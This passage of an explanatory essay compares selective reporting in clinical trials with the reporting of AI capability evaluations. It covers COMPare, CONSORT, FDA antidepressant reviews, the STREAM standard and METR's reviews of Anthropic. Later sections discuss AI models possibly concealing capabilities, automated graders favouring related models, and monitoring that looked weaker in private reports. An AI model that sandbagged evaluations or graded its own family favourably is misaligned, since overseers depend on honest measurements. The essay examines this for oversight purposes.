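These studies came out years after the trials, when many doctors had already read the papers. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct the record as the papers appeared. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, with the registry entry from before the start. They accepted any change the authors had declared in the paper. If they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies, without speculating about motives.

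| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Goldacre and colleagues found something to correct in 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but a single missing secondary outcome was enough to warrant a correction letter. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. Trial authors reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, so their study measures how often trial authors failed to disclose changes but provides little evidence about bias.

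The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted the letters as online comments. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. The 58 letters led to one formal correction of outcome reporting, in the *BMJ*. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters about other outcomes.

### The editors' replies

*Discrepancies between prespecified and reported outcomes* (Laine, Taichman and colleagues, 2016), the reply from *Annals*, objected that registry entries were often vague, outdated or wrong, and preferred checking a paper against the full protocol. A protocol is the better source if outsiders can read it, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. The journal had told readers that one trial's protocol was available on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the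 company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

The editors were right that some registry entries are vague. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, discusses a trial of moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes. Its registered primary outcome was "glycaemic control", which could mean several things. Goldacre's team took it to mean HbA1c, a standard measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The trial's paper reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no significant change. Its primary outcomes included fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, and both were significant. The editors defended this as the authors' own reading of "glycaemic control". That may be so, but the entry doesn't show whether they chose that reading before or after they saw the results. The editors dismissed the comparison because the entry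 was vague, but that vagueness is a reason to warn readers about the trial's paper.

They had a better case on a trial of acupuncture and Alexander technique lessons for neck pain. The registry entry listed pain at 3, 6 and 12 months, while a protocol published more than a year after the trial began listed only 12 months. Goldacre rejected this protocol because it was published after the trial started. That rule is strict, since investigators who choose a time point before seeing any results can't be picking the most flattering one, even after a trial has begun. But readers don't usually know when investigators first saw the results, and a sentence in the paper could have explained the change.

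Laine and colleagues also argued that many changes are justified, for instance when an ethics board requests them or too few patients have the event of interest. Prespecification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre's team agreed that changes can be proper and had counted declared ones as correct reporting. Its criticism was of undeclared changes, which this argument did not address. Authors declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

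The *New England Journal* told Goldacre and colleagues that it lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but papers across the five journals included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The journal also said that interested readers could compare plans with papers themselves. This took Goldacre's trained reviewers between one and seven hours per trial. The journal also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, a reporting checklist that it was publicly listed as endorsing.

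The same journal sent reporters a list of six errors it believed the team had made on one hepatitis C trial. One concerned a planned measurement of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a result for week four, but that was the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. They were defending their own work, but they had posted their coding sheets online for anyone to check, and they acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

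The most persuasive objection came from the investigators on REEACT, a British trial of computerised therapy and the subject of the *BMJ*'s correction. In *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting*, they pointed out that a separate public report on the trial had a chapter on changes to the protocol, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. Drysdale, Goldacre and Heneghan (2016) argued in *Changes to pre-specified outcomes must be declared and explained* that authors must declare changes in the trial paper itself. This rule is more useful to readers, most of whom will never open a second, longer report.

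Lewis's *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* reported that in the spring of 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to publish their original protocols and any changes along with their results. The journal said that it had planned this before the letters arrived. The new policy let outsiders check its trials against the documents that its editors preferred.

### Recent rates and vague plans

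Later studies still find switched outcomes, at rates that depend on the specialty and on what the researchers count. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials (33%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and liver disease trials (27%), most often a change in when the outcome was measured.

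The lowest recent figure for mismatched primary outcomes is 18%, from a 2026 study of transfusion medicine, *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*. The primary outcome differed between the registry entry and the paper in 8 of 45 trials, and the secondary outcomes differed in 30. The study used the final version of each registry entry, so it could not detect cases where investigators had edited the entry to match their results.

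Another 2026 review, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, covered 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Investigators had registered only 13 of them in advance, and only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered one in the registry. This test was stricter than the others because papers that did not define a single primary outcome could not pass, and five of the 13 did not. Together, the recent studies suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of comparable trials change a primary outcome. They don't show a clear decline since 2009.

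Authors still rarely explain the changes. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that 124 of 466 journal articles reported primary outcomes entirely different from those registered, and only four articles gave specific reasons for a mismatch. Some of the 124 may have been follow-up papers that did not need to repeat the main result, since one registration had led to 14 publications, but readers would still need to be told which papers were follow-ups.

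These rates also exclude trials whose registered plans were too vague to check. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that 55 of 413 trials (13%) had registered outcomes too poorly specified to compare with the papers. In cancer research, according to a summary in EASE's *Comparison of primary outcomes in protocols* (2017), poor descriptions in ClinicalTrials.gov often hid changes that the protocols would have exposed. Investigators who register a vague outcome can therefore choose among results without being accused of switching outcomes. An AI developer that registered only the name of a benchmark would be similarly free to choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

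A precise plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre and colleagues had hoped to keep monitoring the five journals but gave up because the work was so heavy and the journals rejected most of their letters. They thought journals could do the checking with less effort. An outsider has to be almost certain of a discrepancy before complaining, whereas an editor who notices a possible mismatch can ask the authors to explain it before publication.

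## Do reporting checklists make reports more complete?

The CONSORT checklist asks trial authors to set out in the paper what they planned, what they measured and what they changed, which makes it easier for an editor to query a mismatch. An international group of trial investigators, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published the first version in 1996, and their successors revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's maxim that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". A companion checklist, SPIRIT, has covered trial protocols since 2013.

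### The items that bear on omission

These items do most to help a reader notice that something is missing:

| Item | What the authors should report | What a reader can then look for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The registry, the trial's number and the date of registration | A plan registered after the trial began |
| 3 | Where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan | Planned outcomes or analyses that are missing from the paper |
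| 10 | Important changes after the start, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons | Changes that the authors did not declare |
| 14 | Every planned primary and secondary outcome, with its exact measure and time point | Outcomes with no result |
| 22 | How many people joined each group, received the treatment and entered the main analysis | Patients who dropped out of the count |
| 26 | For each outcome, the result and the number of people with data | Results that rest on only some of the patients |
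| 27 | All harms in each group | Side effects that the authors played down |

The 2025 revision tightened three of these items. Item 3 used to cover only the protocol. Item 10 now explicitly includes outcomes and analyses that were not in the plan. Under item 26, authors now give the number of participants with data for each outcome at each time point. If 190 of 200 patients finish the blood-pressure trial but only 120 of them have a reading at twelve weeks, a single total for the whole trial would not show the 70 missing readings.

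The revision also added seven items, including ones on how investigators looked for harms, how they handled missing data and whether other researchers can obtain the data. Hopewell and colleagues surveyed 317 people online, mostly specialists in research methods, about the possible changes and then presented the changes to a meeting of 30 experts.

CONSORT relies on authors to answer truthfully. With only the checklist, a reader of the Study 329 paper would have had to accept Keller and colleagues' claim that they chose their extra measures in advance. Item 3 is probably the most useful for finding omissions, because it directs readers to a document the investigators wrote before they knew the results. But authors can satisfy it by promising access that the company then refuses to give, as Gilead did.

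### Did journals' endorsement help?

In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it supported CONSORT in an editorial, mentioned it in the instructions to authors or required a completed checklist with each paper. The paper summarises their review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials, and 29 of those evaluations allowed a comparison between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not.

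For each checklist item, Turner and colleagues divided the share of adequate reports in endorsing journals by the share in other journals. A ratio above 1 means that adequate reporting was more common in endorsing journals. The 99% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| What the report should describe | Ratio | 99% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff were kept from knowing which group the next patient would join | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 2,396 |
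| How the investigators chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 2,231 |
| The scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 513 |
| The treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 638 |
| Who could join the trial | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 | 683 |

Of the review's 27 measures, 25 favoured the endorsing journals. The advantage was statistically significant for the first four measures in the table and for a total score across items. The result for scientific background lost significance when Turner and colleagues dropped the evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

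A ratio does not show how complete the reports were. If 30% of reports in other journals described how staff were kept unaware of the next assignment, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that about 54% of reports in endorsing journals did so, and nearly half would still omit it. Turner and colleagues concluded that reporting remained inadequate even in journals that endorsed CONSORT.

No item that deals directly with omission showed a clear improvement. The ratios for outcomes, participant flow and numbers analysed also favoured the endorsing journals, but the differences were not significant at the 1% level. A lack of data is unlikely to fully explain this, at least for participant flow, because 16 evaluations covering 2,140 trials examined it.

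The review also cannot show that CONSORT caused the improvements, because none of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse the checklist, and the journals that chose to endorse it may already have had more careful editors. Three of the review's five authors led the CONSORT group and a fourth worked for it, although they were frank about these weaknesses in the evidence.

Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether editors at endorsing journals checked papers against the list. If many of these journals left compliance to authors, as the *New England Journal* did, the ratios measure the effect of recommending the checklist, and enforcing it might have a larger effect.

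Another 11 evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. This avoids comparing different journals, but Hopewell and colleagues cite evidence that trial reporting has been improving over time, so later papers might have been better even without the endorsement. Also, for 15 of the 27 measures, fewer than five evaluations had any data.

*Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (2024) illustrates the difficulty. It compared trials of inulin-type fructans, a kind of dietary fibre, published before 2010 with those published from 2010 onward, the year CONSORT was revised. Reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items. In the later period, the odds that a paper included a participant flow diagram were 13 times as high, and the odds that it reported the number of people analysed were about four times as high.

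Those items bear on omission, but the estimates are very imprecise. The true ratio for flow diagrams could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 93. The largest calculable improvement was in registration, with an odds ratio of 31.5 and an interval from 4 to almost 1,500. The journals' registration rule and the 2007 US law also promoted registration, so CONSORT is unlikely to account for all of that improvement.

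Random assignment can separate the effect of a checklist from such trends. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016), researchers recruited journals that recommended CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors revising a paper registered on a website that randomly gave them one of two tools. One produced a checklist tailored to their type of trial, which they had to submit to the editor, and the other only drew a participant flow diagram. The researchers found no important difference in how completely the two groups reported their trials. Both groups had help with the flow diagram, so the study tested what the rest of the checklist adds.

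CONSORT has probably made trial reports somewhat more complete, mainly in how they describe randomisation. There is much less reason to think that a journal's endorsement of CONSORT stops authors from leaving out outcomes, given how many discrepancies Goldacre's team found in the *New England Journal*.

### STREAM, the nearest equivalent in AI

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, their standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in August 2025. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice and suggest that researchers use existing guidelines such as CONSORT.

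STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and other methods used |
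| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, likely improvements, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to certain evaluations. For example, three of the grading criteria apply only if people graded the answers, and three others apply only if a model did.

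Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers and whether it had tools such as web search. A full point requires much more detail, including prompt design, limits on time or output length, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A developer that leaves out part of the minimum gets no points for that criterion, even if it supplies some of the extra detail. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it earns a full point on every criterion.

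McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an invented model, Apex 2.7, which averages 47.3% on a biology test under standard conditions. Extra scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) raises the average to 52.6%. With a larger resource limit as well, and the best of five attempts, the score reaches 63.7%. The invented human experts average 62%. A developer that published only the first score could describe the model as well below expert level, even though its highest score is about level with the experts' average. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routine reporting of such variations will make it harder for developers to choose the most convenient one.

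Graders give credit only for what is in the model report. If a benchmark's creators measured human performance, the developer must repeat their figures in the report to get credit. Drysdale and colleagues argued for a similar rule in the dispute over the REEACT trial.

Some details could help a reader build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. A developer may leave these out without losing points if it states in the report that it has shared them with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and the third party provides a statement about them. This is a sensible compromise, but readers then have to trust the third party. The statement is much more useful if it describes what the third party was able to examine, including whether its staff saw the model's full answers or only the developer's summary.

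### What would have changed the conclusion?

Criterion 6(ii) comes closest to preregistration. At a minimum, the developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For a full point, it must also state whether it had registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. It may change its mind later if it acknowledges the change.

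Before testing, the developer in McCaslin and colleagues' example tells the UK and US government institutes that it will move its model to a higher risk tier if the results meet at least three of five conditions. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

If the results meet only these two conditions, the developer keeps the model in the lower tier, and readers can see that it was one condition short. Without the earlier record, they could not tell whether the developer had always required three conditions or had decided, after seeing two met, that two were not enough.

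However, the criterion only requires a developer to state whether it preregistered its interpretation, so a developer that answers "no" can apparently still earn the full point. The criterion also covers only the meaning of results, so a developer could register its thresholds without listing all the tests it intended to run.

### Three model reports measured against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, which they had all helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports, released between April and June 2025, were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little about chemical and biological tests to score.

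For most tests, two analysts scored the developer's account separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then discussed the scores and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Before finalizing their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

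They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because they counted each pair of alternatives as one. Of the 23, 16 (70%) were each met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

The 70% figure overstates how completely the companies report, because it combines the best passages of all three reports. The o3 report's account of one test of laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but its account of a test with long written answers met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different things. On a virology test that all three used, Google was the only company to give labelled confidence intervals, but also the only one to leave out the scores of human experts.

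Reed and colleagues showed how leaving out a comparison with experts could affect a reader's impression of a model. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison unfairly favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. OpenAI had also used the easier version, and its report didn't explain how that might affect the result.

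Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, including those on sample questions and elicitation. None of the companies gave a sample question from any of the tests. For Claude, this left readers to guess what was in a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The same score would mean very different things depending on whether the questions asked for simple facts or detailed planning. None of the reports described elicitation in enough detail for readers to judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak attempt to test it.

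None of the companies stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion, either. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but readers also need to know how the results combine. If a model passes two thresholds out of six, a developer with no stated rule can call that reassuring or alarming. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask it to preregister only an indicative set of results.

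The companies wrote all three reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show that they ignored it. Three reports are also too few to describe the industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they recommended scoring later models' reports too. No one seems to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 model report, so it is hard to say how much reporting has changed since.

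The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, contains some of the kind of detail they wanted. It concludes that a model called Beam adds only limited risk in areas including biological weapons. It gives the maximum output per model call (65,536 tokens, or small units of text) and states that the testers used the highest available reasoning effort. It also names the three models that jointly graded the answers on three of its biology tests.

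One of those graders, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models tested. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and marked them more favourably. Readers therefore have some reason to be cautious about GPT-OSS-120B's scores on these three tests, which they would not have known without the disclosure.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers filling in a long checklist, or on outsiders reading each report closely. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that studies AI evaluation, has tried to automate much of this work. Its system, *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, gathers published results and information about models and benchmarks into one database. It flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation and results that may not be comparable, and shows who reported each score. It covers 5,816 models,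 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported results. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation.

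Part of the apparent gap may come from how the database collects results. It takes many of them from leaderboards and standard testing software, so it may miss a setting that a developer gave only in a long model report. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system checks for, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the collection that supplies much of this information. The other benchmarks' papers may contain documentation that the database lacks.

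The database also has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but 0.0% of entries had one. This is weak evidence about how often researchers preregister, because it may only mean that nobody had entered the links. Still, a user of the database can't compare any of its results with a plan. The system's designers deliberately limited it to information likely to appear in published material, and left commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems.

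### Tests that nobody reports

Graders using STREAM assess the evaluations in the model report. The developer in the earlier example, which runs twelve evaluations and publishes nine, could therefore earn full points on all nine, and graders would not mark the other three. It could also raise its average by leaving out a test it had documented badly.

STREAM helps readers notice omissions within a published test. Under its criteria, the developer should state how many questions it used, how many the full test contains and how many times it ran the test. If the developer used 40 questions out of 100, readers can ask how it chose them. But none of the criteria covers the total number of evaluations the developer ran.

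To earn a full point for explaining its overall conclusion, a developer must briefly describe any important evidence besides the benchmarks, which can include unpublished tests. McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, for example, mentions internal assessments of 12 threat scenarios that were too sensitive to report in detail. But a developer that left out such assessments would lose points only if the graders learned of them some other way.

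The same difficulty affects requirements that apply only in some cases, such as the duty to disclose changes to a benchmark's recommended method. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has failed to comply, so the failure may not affect the developer's score.

CONSORT makes missing outcomes easier to spot, because authors must give the trial's registration number and the location of its protocol. Readers can then compare the outcomes in the paper with those in the registration and protocol. But investigators who never publish a paper on their trial don't fill in the checklist, so readers still need the registry to find the trial.

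Collecting published results on a larger scale doesn't solve the problem either. Visitors to the EvalEval Coalition's website can report a number missing from the database, but they have to supply a source, which they can't do for a result that a company has never released.

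## What do independent reviewers' documents show that companies' reports do not?

If a company never mentions a test in its reports, outsiders can learn about it only from someone who has seen the company's files. The FDA has seen drug companies' files, and researchers have used its published reviews to measure how much journal articles mislead doctors. AI developers have recently begun to open their files to outside evaluators, but the developers decide how much to show and can often cut what the evaluators publish.

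### Why the FDA knows about more trials than journals do

Before a company first tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA a notice that includes a plan for the trial. The agency therefore knows about the trial, and usually which primary outcome it will measure, before anyone has seen a result. In effect, the FDA had a private registry of trials long before ClinicalTrials.gov opened.

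When a company applies to the FDA to sell a drug, it must submit all relevant trials, whatever they found, along with the data. FDA statisticians can then run the analysis that the protocol specified instead of accepting the company's version. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a sceptical essay on antidepressant research, argues that this process leaves less room for manipulating analyses and distorting results.

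Companies also have more reason to be candid with the FDA than with a journal. A company that hid a failed trial from the FDA could lose approval for its drug, but before 2007 no federal law required it to make that trial's results public.

The FDA's published reviews cover the trials up to a drug's approval, so they usually omit any that the company runs later.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

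Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, used the agency's reviews to check the published evidence on antidepressants. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he and his colleagues started with the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and contacted the companies when they couldn't find one.

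For each trial, the researchers compared the FDA's verdict with the impression the article gave. The FDA had called some trials "questionable", meaning that the drug failed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several others.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
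| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA had judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. The 11 trials in the middle of the table are especially troubling because anyone checking for missing papers would have found a paper for each and looked no further.

Turner's team also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They used the standardised effect size, which is the difference in average improvement between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). The effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA data, so the published figure was about 32% higher. If the standard deviation on a depression scale were 8 points, the drugs' average advantage over placebo would be about 3.3 points in the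 articles and 2.5 in the FDA data. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo in the FDA data.

The size of the problem varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, but 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials did not. Using the FDA data instead of the published articles cut the effect size by 10% for fluoxetine and by 41% for nefazodone.

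Without the FDA's reviews, even a careful reader of the articles would have had little sign that 23 trials were missing. Statisticians often look for missing trials by plotting each trial's result against its size. If companies have left small, disappointing trials unpublished, the published small trials will look suspiciously good. In the same reanalysis, plots of the published antidepressant data showed no such pattern for any of the 12 drugs.

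Turner's team could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them, so it is unclear who was to blame. A doctor choosing a drug would have been misled in either case.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covered 105 trials, the original 74 plus 31 of newer drugs. The FDA had judged 52 of them to be negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published in journals. Ten of the 25 articles made the trial look positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or by swapping primary and secondary ones. Five more reported the failure but suggested in the abstract that the treatment worked. Only ten of the 52 trials had an article that plainly reported the disappointing result. As with Study 329, only someone with a record of the original plan could detect the switches, and in these cases that record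 came from the FDA.

### Did reporting improve?

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journal articles reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, seven (47%) had articles that agreed with the FDA's verdict, compared with about one in ten of the older trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

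The journal articles also overstated the newer drugs' effects by less. The effect size for these drugs was 0.29 in the articles and 0.24 in the FDA data, and this gap of 0.05 was half the gap for the older drugs. Registration and the 2007 reporting law may have helped, but the sample is small, and comparing two sets of drugs can't separate the effects of these measures from those of everything else that changed. More than half of the unsuccessful trials still had no article, or had one that misrepresented them.

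Antidepressants may be a worse case than most. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) compared FDA reviews with journal articles on antipsychotic drugs. Four of the 24 trials were unpublished, and the effect size was about 8% larger in the articles than in the FDA reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. The problem is widespread, though. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples from 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments.

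### What the FDA leaves out

The FDA's own disclosures have sometimes been selective. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on a Freedom of Information Act request for all the releasable information on six leading antidepressants. The material the agency released left out the average improvement in nine trials. The agency considered all nine adequate and well controlled, but the drug had not significantly outperformed placebo in any of them. Averaging only the remaining trials would have overestimated the drugs' benefits.

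When GSK settled Spitzer's lawsuit, it agreed to post trial summaries on its online register. The researchers recovered the data for four of the nine trials from that register. For these four trials, the company's site had more information than the regulator's files.

Before it releases a review, the FDA removes trade secrets, such as details of how a company makes a drug, and anything that would identify a patient. It doesn't publish the patient-level data that its statisticians analyse. Companies may argue that a passage is confidential, but the agency decides under disclosure law what to publish.

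For many years the largest gap concerned drugs that the FDA turned down. The agency explains a refusal to the company in a "complete response letter", which it traditionally kept private, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's announcement. FDA staff checked how reliable these announcements were in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015). They divided 61 letters into 687 statements and found only 14% of them in the companies' press releases. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

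In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for products it had since approved. In September it released another 89, including some about products it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters promptly. The agency redacts the letters for the same reasons it redacts its reviews. A letter gives only the grounds for refusal, so for a drug that never reaches the market, outsiders still lack the full analysis they would get for an approved one.

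### What METR found in Anthropic's internal report

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but the evaluation group METR has begun to review evidence that Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic periodically issues reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend) rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Anthropic published a redacted version and kept a fuller one for internal use.

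*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the report's internal version for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

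The internal version also contained examples left out of the public version, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest AI parallel to Turner's work, since the company's public account alone would have given readers too favourable an impression.

However, the three reviewers had much less evidence than the FDA does. They worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. An FDA reviewer in the same position would have only the company's summary of a trial, without the patient data. If Anthropic's staff had run a test and left it out of the internal report too, METR would have had no way to discover it.

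Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not alter any conclusions.

### A closer look in November

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The stated aim was to narrow the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding. Separately, METR had by then spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

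Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the project, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR examined internal figures on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses and how well its unreleased models score on benchmarks. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the project, Brinsa (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not test the unreleased models or ask to. METR's evidence was therefore largely Anthropic's own measurements, along with what Anthropic's staff said about them.

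In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

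The public part of the argument relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure for Anthropic was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

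The unreleased models' scores made AI progress look faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an alarmed commentary on the findings, observes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that a single strong release explained the jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain. Turner's unpublished trials made the drugs look weaker, but in both cases outsiders who used only public results were working from an unrepresentative sample.

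### Two versions of the same report

METR also compared the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about this acceleration. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, although a factor above two seemed plausible.

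METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

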